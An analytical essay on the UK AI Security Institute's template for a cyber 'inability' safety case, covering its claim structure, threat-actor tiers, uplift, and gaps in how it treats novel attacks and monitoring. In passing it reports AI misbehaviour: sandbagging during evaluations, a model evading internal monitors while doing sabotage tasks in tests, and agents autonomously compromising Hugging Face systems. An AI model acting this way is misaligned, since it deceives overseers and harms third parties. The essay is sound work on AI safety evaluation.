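# The UK AI Safety Institute's cyber inability safety case template: how its argument works and where it is weakest

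## What a safety case is and what the 2024 template set out to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, published a template for one such case. A developer who filled it in would argue that an AI system is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument, an argument that the system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. "Frontier AI" means the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. The developer would split the main claim into smaller claims until each could be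 supported by a test score, an expert's judgment or a documented procedure.

Safety cases were in use long before they were applied to AI, and they developed in British industries where one accident can kill many people. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to the nuclear accident at Windscale in the late 1950s. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, a history by an offshore safety official in Australia, starts from the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Under that Act a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard condition of the licence is that the operator produces and maintains an adequate safety case. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people on the site and a disaster struck Seveso in Italy two years later. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety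 report on their dangerous substances, the accidents that might happen and the measures against them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, according to Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*. Regulations of 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by the British workplace safety regulator. Aviation, railways, defence and autonomous vehicles use safety cases too.

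Before safety cases, assurance in these industries mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could obey every rule without assessing its system as a whole. In a safety case, the company must state an objective (what "safe enough" means), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Wilkinson adds two conditions that the British regimes share. The operator writes the case, because it knows the installation best, and a competent, independent regulator scrutinises it and can prohibit the activity.

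### Inability among the arguments for safety

The argument depends on why the developer thinks the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four possible reasons. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the catastrophe even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause it if left unrestricted, but the measures around it prevent this. Their example is a system that could develop a weapon of mass destruction with open access to the internet but cannot do so under the monitoring in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do serious harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisors, themselves shown to be trustworthy, that another AI system is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move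 from inability to control, then trustworthiness, then deference as systems grow more powerful.

They also give the usual structure of an inability argument. A red team, people whose job is to think like an adversary, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, testable tasks chosen so that a system unable to do them would also be unable to cause harm in those ways. The developer shows that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task done well), that fine-tuning does bring out what the system can do, and that the system will stay incapable for as long as the deployment lasts. The developer must also show that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who will use the system. The 2024 template applies this structure to hacking and spells out how the parts connect.

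The links between the argument's steps matter because developers were already reasoning this way without writing it down. The AI Security Institute's web post accompanying the paper, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, describes inability as the argument that evaluators implicitly make whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The Institute expected to keep needing this argument, because even a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse by customers must still argue that the system could not cause harm on its own initiative.

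### The notation: claims, arguments, evidence

Goemans and colleagues diagram their argument in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation safety engineers developed for other industries. They preferred it to the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, because its diagrams are simpler for newcomers.

A claim is a statement about the world. Claims at the top of the diagram tend to be vague, for example that the system cannot uplift cyberattackers, and nobody could prove such a thing directly. Claims at the bottom are specific enough to check, for example that the system scored no higher than a given human baseline on a given set of tasks. (A baseline is the score that people of a given skill level reach on the same tasks.)

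Arguments connect claims to other claims, and the template relies mainly on two types, decomposition and substitution. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts that together are meant to cover it. For example, to show that a system poses no cyber risk, the developer might identify every critical attack scenario and show that none carries unacceptable risk. This works only if the list is complete. CAE diagrams show this assumption as a side-claim attached to the argument, so that a reviewer can challenge it separately. Goemans and colleagues point out in a footnote that the example also assumes individually acceptable risks remain acceptable when added together.

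Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that can be tested. For example, "the system is bad at discovering vulnerabilities" (weaknesses in software or networks that let an intruder in) becomes "the system fails this suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks". The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a later safety case in the same notation, states that a substitution always needs a side-claim, while a decomposition needs one unless the parts logically imply the whole.

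Evidence is the bottom layer. It may be a test result, an expert's opinion, a development log or an outside review, and several pieces often support one claim. For the claim that the system scored below a baseline, the evidence would be the scores, ideally with an independent check for mistakes in running the test or interpreting the results.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, its evidence or an inference might fail. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system happens to do badly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method for judging confidence to parts of this template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, and they sort defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a log of the system breaking into a network that it supposedly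 could not enter. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as a faulty scoring script would. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its connection to the claim. The hand-picked tasks are an undercutting defeater because the low scores are real but are weak evidence of what the system cannot do.

Each node in the diagram is labelled C for a claim, A for an argument, E for evidence or D for a defeater, followed by a number. An x marks a side-claim, as in C5.x. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent that still uses the same kinds of node, though its side-claims are called warrants.

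### The authors and their aims

Arthur Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jonas Schuett at GovAI wrote the paper with Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving at the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They posted it on 12 November 2024, and the Institute published its summary two days later. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better fitted the Institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

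The template covers cyber because the near-term risk was relatively well established and researchers had a fairly developed picture of who might attack what, and how. It uses an inability argument because that is the simplest and best understood argument for why a system will not do something, and developers of the systems then on the market were mostly relying on it already. The hope was that an explicit version would show people exactly where they disagree. The Institute reported that feedback on drafts had already revealed many such disagreements, and that the explicit version also made it easier to see where the argument would fail for future systems.

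Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept. The AI system in it is hypothetical, and the evidence nodes describe the kind of evidence a developer would need without supplying any. Goemans and colleagues say that the template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could turn out to be false, which would invalidate the conclusion. They limit it to the decision to deploy a system, leaving aside earlier decisions they also consider important, such as whether to train it at all. They leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, and assume that whoever decides has already weighed the system's benefits. Other dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of human control, appear in the diagram only as boxes marked out of scope.

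In its own post, the Institute applied the argument more narrowly, considering the template "a good and indicative argument" that a system is not dangerous if its capabilities are low enough. The Institute would be less confident as test results approached the thresholds, and more capable systems would need more complex arguments, for example about safeguards. Even for a current system, a full safety case would also have to cover organisational factors such as the developer's safety culture. The Institute still invited developers to start applying templates like this one to real systems.

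### Threat actors and uplift

The template's central question is whom the system would help, and by how much. To answer it, Goemans and colleagues rank threat actors in seven tiers, which an appendix defines by skill, money, time and tools.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Money and time for an operation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Technical Novice | No technical, coding or security expertise, e.g. a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000, several weeks | Commercial AI models, basic AI-enabled tools |
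| Technical Non-Expert | Some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, e.g. a data analyst or engineer | Up to $1,000, several weeks | Commercial AI models, basic AI-enabled tools |
| Cybersecurity Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional security experience, less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | Up to $1,000, several weeks | Commercial AI models, basic AI-enabled tools |
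| Cybersecurity Practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience and a technical specialism | Up to $1,000 | Commercial AI models, repurposed penetration-testing tools |
| Cybersecurity Expert | Listed in the ranking, with no definition of its own | – | – |
| Moderately Resourced Nation State | Such states, and commercial intrusion companies with many specialists | $1–10 million, several months | Advanced AI tools, proprietary information, specialised agent software |
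| Well-Resourced Nation State | States with deep expertise in every part of the field | $10 million to $1 billion, years | Bespoke systems, e.g. models fine-tuned on private data |

Penetration testing is authorised hacking of a system to find its weak points. The four lowest tiers have the same $1,000 budget, so they differ almost entirely in skill and experience. The two nation-state tiers have budgets at least a thousand times larger. For the novice and nation-state tiers, the template gives equivalents on the scale of attackers in a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues on protecting AI model weights, which is also the source of most of the template's attack scenarios.

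Uplift means using the AI system to raise a threat actor's ability to conduct cyberattacks to the equivalent of a higher tier on this ladder. A data analyst who uses the system to break into a power company's network as effectively as someone with two years in security has received uplift, but one who only works somewhat faster and remains less effective than an apprentice has not. The definition also excludes an attacker who stays at the same level of skill but attacks ten times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for further work on larger-scale and more frequent attacks, and on AI systems that act on their own without a human attacker. Their appendix also uses "uplift" more loosely in one place, for any increase in performance that a randomised trial of AI assistance might measure.

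### The chain from top to bottom

The template's diagram starts with O, the objective of a complete safety case that would deal with every kind of danger. Goemans and colleagues include O to show where their own argument would fit. That argument begins one level down with C1.1, the claim that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

C1.1 splits into two claims. C2.1 is that the system would not uplift threat actors who use conventional cyberattacks, in any realistic setting and without safeguards. Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already understand and see in practice, and a realistic setting includes the extra tools, fine-tuning and computing power that people typically add to a model. C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which use methods not yet known. A side-claim, C2.x, is that these two categories cover every relevant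 attack. Since nobody can write a test for an unknown method, the evidence for C2.2 consists of post-release monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. The lower levels of the argument concern only conventional attacks.

Under C2.1 the developer lists risk models, which are scenarios that each combine a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one of them in C3.1, the claim that the system cannot uplift a Technical Non-Expert in discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or health services. The developer must examine at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. The side-claim C3.x is that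 the selection of risk models is adequate.

The developer next moves from the scenario to proxy tasks. C4.1 and C4.2 concern two suites of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. CTF tasks are hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string. Each suite has a threshold score tied to the threat-actor tiers. In this example, the system must not lift the Technical Non-Expert to the level of a Cybersecurity Apprentice or above. The side-claim C4.x is that the tasks and thresholds are good enough that a system scoring below the threshold on both suites gives no cause for concern about C3.1. The developer supports C4.x by defending the choice of tasks (C5.1) and the thresholds (C5.2), using expert estimates and experiments with human participants. A further claim, C5.x, is that nothing else about the proxy tasks matters.

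The developer then chooses one or more evaluation set-ups (C6.1 to C6.n). The system may attempt the tasks alone, attempt them with hints from a human supervisor, or help human participants attempt them. Side-claim C6.x is that the chosen set-ups adequately address the risk model. For a given set-up, C7.1 is the claim that the system did not reach the threshold.

A low score proves little if the testers' elicitation, meaning their use of prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning, failed to bring out the system's full ability. The side-claim C7.x is therefore that no under-elicitation occurred, and the developer defends it against two possible causes. C8.1 covers testers putting in less effort or skill than the attacker in the risk model could be expected to, and C8.2 covers sandbagging, where the system deliberately underperforms. Records of the elicitation work, independent review and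 the results of fine-tuning serve as evidence. C8.x is the claim that under-elicitation has no other important source, which Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence, as they do C2.x and C5.x.

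## The top claim and its split into known and novel attacks

Goemans and colleagues support C1.1, the claim that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with two much stronger claims. C1.1 allows acceptable risk, but C2.1 rules out any uplift through conventional attacks, for any threat actor in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. C2.2 rules out any risk from novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can assert such claims without qualification, in this case or in most practical safety cases.

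### Why the lower claims are absolute

Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable". They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. They concede that a threshold in words leaves significant room for interpretation, but consider it the most honest option for now.

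This choice pushes the lower claims towards zero uplift. If a developer admitted that a system gave attackers some uplift, a reviewer would want to know how much harm it would cause and whether that harm was acceptable. The template has no node for such an estimate and no number to compare it with. Only zero uplift seems to need no estimate. The argument therefore suits systems so weak at hacking that nobody would worry about them, and is of little use for systems that help attackers even slightly.

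Without a harm estimate, C2.1 is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. If a chatbot teaches a disgruntled office worker enough to attack a company as effectively as a data analyst with no security knowledge, the worker has moved from Non-Technical Novice to Technical Non-Expert. That counts as uplift under the appendix's definition, so C2.1 is false, even though the danger has hardly changed.

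In an invented example at the other end, a hundred criminal groups each attack ten targets a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage with each success. Their yearly damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million. An AI system then lets each group attack a hundred targets a year with the same skill. The damage rises to $100 million, but no group has moved up a tier, so C2.1 can still be true. Tiers rank attackers by ability, but estimating harm also requires knowing how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much damage each success causes. Goemans and colleagues define cyber risk in terms of harm, including injury, damage to property or the environment, and interference with fundamental rights, but no claim below C1.1 estimates any of these harms.

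A developer could make a weaker claim instead. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of two probabilities:

P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf)

Here P_c is the probability of safety stated in the claim, and P_conf is the confidence that the argument for the claim deserves. A developer who claims that the system poses no cyber risk sets P_c to 1, which probably lowers P_conf. The developer could instead claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than some number of billions in damage, or some number of deaths, is at most Z%. That claim is easier to believe, but it requires a kind of harm estimate that Goemans and colleagues consider infeasible.

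Weaker claims would also need an extra assumption. One level higher, where overall risk divides into cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and so on, the template includes a side-claim (C1.X) that the developer has found all the major areas of risk and that the risks remain acceptable when added together. C2.x, the side-claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover every relevant attack, says nothing about adding the risks. This doesn't matter while the risk is zero under both C2.1 and C2.2, because the total is then zero too. But if a developer weakened both claims to "acceptable" risk, two risks that were each just under the limit could together exceed it.

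### Whether every attack is either conventional or novel

Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for C2.x because they consider it logically true, since conventional and novel attacks are opposites. This would be correct if "novel" meant "not conventional", but their appendix defines the terms separately. A conventional cyberattack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed. A novel cyberattack is a potential future attack that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. Some attacks, including some of the cases below, fit neither definition.

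| Attack | Conventional? | Novel? | Where it leaves the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a familiar technique on ten times as many targets | Yes | No | In C2.1's category, but C2.1 counts only a rise in tier |
| An AI agent breaks into a network on its own initiative, using familiar techniques | Yes | No | In C2.1's category, but there is no threat actor to uplift |
| Attackers use standard methods to find and exploit a flaw nobody knew about | Yes | No | C2.1 covers it and testers can test for it |
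| Attackers use a technique that researchers have published but nobody has seen in a real attack | No, because it is not currently observed | No, because the method is known | Neither claim covers it |
| Attackers use a technique that defenders have seen but do not yet understand | No, because it is not well understood | Doubtful | Possibly neither |
| A skilled person invents a new method with ordinary help from a chatbot | No | Doubtful, because the AI's part in it is not speculative | Possibly neither |

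The most serious gap in the definitions is probably techniques that researchers have published but attackers haven't used. Attackers may have ignored a technique because it takes too much expert labour, which AI systems could make cheap. Testers could write tasks for these techniques today, since researchers have already described them. But a developer who followed the definitions literally would neither test for them under C2.1 nor watch for them under C2.2.

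The template's conventional branch covers the discovery of previously unknown flaws, often called zero-day vulnerabilities. Its suite of discovery tasks, described in the appendix, runs from finding an already catalogued vulnerability to finding complex new ones beyond the reach of existing tools. "Novel" in the template must therefore refer to the method of attack, so an attack that finds and exploits a new flaw by familiar means is still conventional.

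A small change of wording would close the gaps between the definitions. If "conventional" covered techniques that are well understood *or* currently observed, and "novel" covered everything else, C2.x would be true by definition. The novel category would then contain only techniques that are neither well understood nor currently observed, which seems close to what Goemans and colleagues intended. Redefining only "novel" as "not conventional" would also make C2.x true, but it would move the published techniques into the branch where the developer monitors instead of testing.

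Neither change helps with scale or with AI systems acting on their own. Those attacks already have a category, but C2.1 is too narrow to rule them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, mentions an autonomous attack in which AI agents compromised systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber test called ExploitGym. Nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, so the agents were not raising a human attacker's skill. OpenAI now treats such autonomous action as a separate route to harm, alongside misuse by malicious users, and applies safeguards against it during development as well as after release. A complete safety case built on the template might deal with such incidents under loss of control, which Goemans and colleagues place out of scope. But C1.1 refers to cyber risk in general, which includes an AI agent breaking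 into a company's network.

The split also changes over time, since both definitions contain the word "currently". An attack that is novel on release day becomes conventional once defenders have seen it and worked out how it operates. It then falls under C2.1, but the developer's original tests for C2.1 will not have covered it. A developer who discovers a new kind of attack therefore has to revisit the argument for C2.1 too.

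### What supports the claim about novel attacks

Goemans and colleagues note that earlier language model releases had not led to any novel cyberattacks, and that it was speculative whether later ones would. Because testers cannot check for unknown attack methods, C2.2 rests on three pieces of evidence about the period after deployment.

E2.1 is evidence that the developer adequately monitors the AI system, its use in other companies' products, and the wider threat landscape. This would probably mean working with governments and specialist firms that mine cyber threat data, joining the centres through which companies in an industry warn each other of attacks, and regularly reviewing new research. E2.2 is the revision protocol, a policy document attached to the safety case. E2.3 is the emergency protocol for taking the system offline if there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

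All three describe what the developer will do rather than what the system can do, so they cannot show inability. Even a perfect response to monitoring begins only after a novel attack has happened. At most, this evidence could show that a novel attack would not do unacceptable harm before the developer stopped it. Goemans and colleagues write roughly this in their text, where they describe the purpose of monitoring as ensuring that novel attacks do not pose unacceptable risk. The node in their diagram is worded more strongly, as a claim that the system poses no risk.

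The branch also relies on safeguards, although inability arguments are supposed to hold without them. The appendix defines a safeguard as a technical or social mechanism designed to prevent, mitigate or manage the risks of deploying the system, which includes monitoring and an emergency shutdown. In Clymer and colleagues' categories of safety argument, this half of the argument is closer to control than to inability.

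Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for this branch but leave it to a fuller safety case to answer them. D2.1 is that a novel attack could cause harm faster than the people monitoring can notice and react. This is especially serious for open-source models, since anyone can copy and redistribute them and the developer cannot effectively take them offline. E2.3 is close to meaningless for such a model, and Goemans and colleagues say that its safety case may need more foresight in modelling the risks. D2.2 is that developers have strong incentives against the most extreme responses, such as shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market.

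Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold by polling 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different professional roles, and averaging the answers over ten runs. The average probability was about 71% for D2.1 and about 67% for D2.2. These figures mainly show that a language model rates both objections as plausible.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is better evidence on both. On monitoring, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less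 likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. Still, a developer relying on E2.1 needs its monitoring to keep up with the system, and that was harder with Astra than with Sol.

The evidence on incentives is more encouraging. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. So a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But these delays affected training and an unreleased product, whereas D2.2 concerns a model that customers already pay for and depend on. Switching that off would cost considerably more.

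### The missing argument and a proposed repair

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, University of York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that C2.2 rests directly on evidence, with no argument between the two. In their view, this misses a core part of safety case notation, which exists to explain through argument why the evidence justifies the claim. They use C2.2 as an example in a broader criticism of how AI researchers have borrowed from safety engineering.

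The objection is too quick if it is only about notation. CAE allows evidence directly beneath a claim at the bottom of a diagram, and Barrett and colleagues list this step, which they call evidence incorporation, among its standard building blocks. The template uses the same step elsewhere without trouble. It rests the claim that the system did not exceed a certain score directly on the test result, and a reader can see at once how the result supports the claim.

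The objection applies much more strongly to the gap between C2.2 and its evidence. Goemans and colleagues write that developers must refine claims until they are specific enough for evidence to substantiate them, but they did not refine "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". To infer this claim from a monitoring plan and two protocols, a reader must assume that monitoring would catch a new attack in time, that the developer would then act, that taking the system offline would stop the harm, and that any harm done by then would be tolerable. None of these assumptions appears as a claim in the diagram, so a reviewer has no node at which to dispute them.

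Barrett and colleagues had already supplied much of the missing argument in 2025. They expanded C2.2 into a small tree of claims to try out Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. Each step in the tree has an explicit side-claim, which they call a warrant. They stress that the details are hypothetical and that the result is not a strong argument.

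The part of the tree they develop most is a seven-day rule. Claim C2.2.1 is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline. It divides into three claims:

- Incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day (C2.2.1.1).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack (C2.2.1.2).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false (C2.2.1.3).

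The warrant, W2.2.1, is that these activities follow one another without delay. The step is then a valid deduction, since one, five and one make seven. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt one of the three claims or the warrant, each of which appears separately in the diagram. This makes D2.2, for instance, much more specific. The evidence for the last claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and its warrant is that the test represents real conditions. Evidence that executives would ignore the protocol under commercial pressure counts directly against that warrant.

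Another claim, C2.2.3, is that a novel attack made possible by AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. Barrett and colleagues infer this by substitution from the claim that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. A body of theory outside the safety case, perhaps one standardised by an industry committee, would justify treating past attacks as a guide to AI-enabled ones.

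This is a clear improvement on the original. It answers the objection about the missing argument, and it replaces "no risk" with a claim that events could prove wrong. It also brings back a number, which Goemans and colleagues had avoided, and Barrett and colleagues point out that a limit in dollars leaves out harms that are not monetary. There are other problems with the numbers as well:

- The seven days of the shutdown rule include the day needed to detect the attack, but the seven days of the historical comparison start at detection. Damage done before detection drops out of the comparison.
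- The historical attacks happened without help from the AI system in question. If the system makes attacks faster or larger, past losses are a poor guide to future ones, and this is the very possibility that the safety case is meant to exclude.
- Taking the system offline prevents further use of it. It does not remove intruders from networks they have already entered or recover data they have stolen, so harm can continue after the seventh day.
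- Read literally, the last one-day limit starts when the top-level claim *becomes false*, which may be long before anybody knows about it. The rule works only if the clock starts when the developer realises that the claim is false.

The claim about detection is the weakest of the three. Barrett and colleagues think the defeater against it would quite likely hold, because attackers work hard to stay hidden and sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without anyone noticing. If the defeater is significant and the developer cannot remove it, they write, the case has failed to achieve its top-level claim.

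A developer could strengthen the detection claim by combining different sources of information. Barrett and colleagues suggest automated analysis of chat groups on the dark web, together with threat reports shared by companies' security teams. They borrow a formula from Assurance 2.0 for how much a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

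The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence, E₂, raises confidence in the claim C. The right side is large when E₂ is unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is also true. A second monitoring source that keeps reporting the same attacks as the first therefore adds little confidence. Experts would still have to judge the probabilities in the formula.

If the developer has done all this and a small doubt remains about whether monitoring is fast enough, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to explicitly assess the likelihood and severity of the leftover risk and decide whether to accept it. Barrett and colleagues get stuck at this step. The developer chose monitoring because nobody could foresee novel attacks well enough to test for them. Without that foresight, the developer now has to estimate how likely an unforeseen attack is to escape detection for more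 than a day and how much harm it would do.

They suspect the same problem will arise for other dangers from frontier AI whenever a developer relies on monitoring for things nobody can describe beforehand. They tentatively suggest putting more weight on resilience, by arguing that the targeted systems could withstand or recover from an unforeseen attack. That would move part of the burden from the AI developer to the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, whom the developer does not control.

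Feakins and colleagues draw on the practice of established industries, where a named risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more to reduce it, and the safety case documents every action taken to deal with it. The template has no risk owner for novel attacks. Naming one would make clear who is answerable for the decision, but that person would have no better estimate of the risk to base it on.

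### Whether a developer can still make the top claim

In 2024 developers mostly relied on inability, but OpenAI no longer does so for its leading models. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, sorts models by dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In February 2026 it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. In August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

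The August announcement would already have stopped an inability argument. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system lacks the capability, so the claim fails if the developer can't rule the capability out, even if nobody has proved that the system has it.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The first condition concerns what the template would call conventional attacks, and the second is close to its novel ones. OpenAI's published evidence is mainly about the first. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws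 in a hardened browser and chained exploits to escape its protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

C2.1 seems unlikely to hold given such results, because with safeguards off, a data analyst could ask a system like this to do work that normally takes experts. The results are weaker evidence about C2.2, since exploiting new flaws does not require a new kind of attack. However, OpenAI's second condition suggests that testers could look for novelty in advance. They would not need to know a new strategy beforehand to recognise that a system had reached its goal by an undocumented route. Such tests could give C2.2 some evidence of actual inability, which it lacks in the template.

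C1.1, the top claim, refers only to acceptable risk. OpenAI made much the same claim when it released Astra on the grounds that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that detect abuse, monitoring, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer in this position can still argue for C1.1, but has to replace C2.1 with an argument about safeguards.

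A newer release supports the same point. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company offers it only to vetted customers and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to OpenAI, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, a volume of work that a ladder of skill tiers cannot measure.

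Developers are most likely to keep using inability arguments for smaller models, but a small model is not necessarily weak at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A developer with a much weaker system could still defend C2.1 by testing. To establish C1.1, it would also need a better argument for C2.2 than the template provides, and would have to account for attacks at larger scale and for harm the system might do on its own.

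## Choosing which attack scenarios to test

C2.1 is the claim that the system would not uplift anyone who uses conventional cyberattacks. In step A2, the developer replaces it with narrower claims, C3.1 to C3.n. Each rules out uplift in one risk model, which combines a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. Harm vectors, or ways of doing harm, include exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malware, and spear phishing (deceptive messages that use personal information about the recipient). Targets range from hardened critical national infrastructure, whose operators continuously update their defences, run audits and train their staff, to soft targets, which Goemans and colleagues define as everything that is not critical national infrastructure.

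Seven tiers of threat actor, these three harm vectors and three kinds of target (hardened infrastructure, other infrastructure and soft targets) give 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 risk models. Nine of these don't apply because the best-resourced states are already in the top tier, which leaves 54. A real list of harm vectors would be longer, and each risk model would need its own tasks and thresholds. No developer will test them all, so the argument needs a reason why testing a few is enough.

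### A data analyst attacks a power company

Goemans and colleagues work through the example of C3.1, the claim that the system cannot uplift a Technical Non-Expert in discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The attacker might be a data analyst trying to break into a power company's network. C3.1 is false if the system makes the analyst as effective at this as a Cybersecurity Apprentice.

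The template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, but this example has neither the least skilled attacker nor the easiest target. The Non-Technical Novice ranks below the Technical Non-Expert, and soft targets are easier to attack than infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues have some justification for starting above the bottom tier, because they define "easiest" as the least sophisticated capabilities *that may be used to cause harm*. A novice who moves up one skill level may still pose no danger, but deciding at which level the danger begins requires the harm estimate that the template lacks.

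The choice of target is harder to justify. A system too weak to help the analyst attack a power company might still help attack a small firm with outdated software, and criminals make money from attacking such firms. C3.1 could therefore be true of a system that enables a good deal of harm. Goemans and colleagues present their risk models as illustrations and do not aim to be exhaustive, but a developer who used only those models would be making a mistake. At a minimum, the list also needs attacks on poorly defended targets, and phishing, which takes different skills from exploiting software.

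### Whether help reaches weaker attackers first

Goemans and colleagues justify testing only the easiest risk models by arguing that if the system cannot enable these basic scenarios, another area of high concern is unlikely. The AI Security Institute writes in its summary that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of more difficult ones.

The Institute's version is about what the system can do, while C2.1 is about how much the system helps a person. A system that cannot find a simple flaw probably cannot find a subtle one either, so the Institute's version is a reasonable, though fallible, rule. To get from "no uplift for the data analyst" to "no uplift for anyone", the developer must also assume that the system never helps stronger attackers before it helps weaker ones. The diagram does not include this premise.

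A little notation shows when the premise holds. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the unaided abilities of the tiers from lowest to highest, let *a* be the ability of the AI system, and let f(hᵢ, a) be what an attacker of tier *i* achieves with the system. The system uplifts tier *i* if

f(hᵢ, a) ≥ hᵢ₊₁

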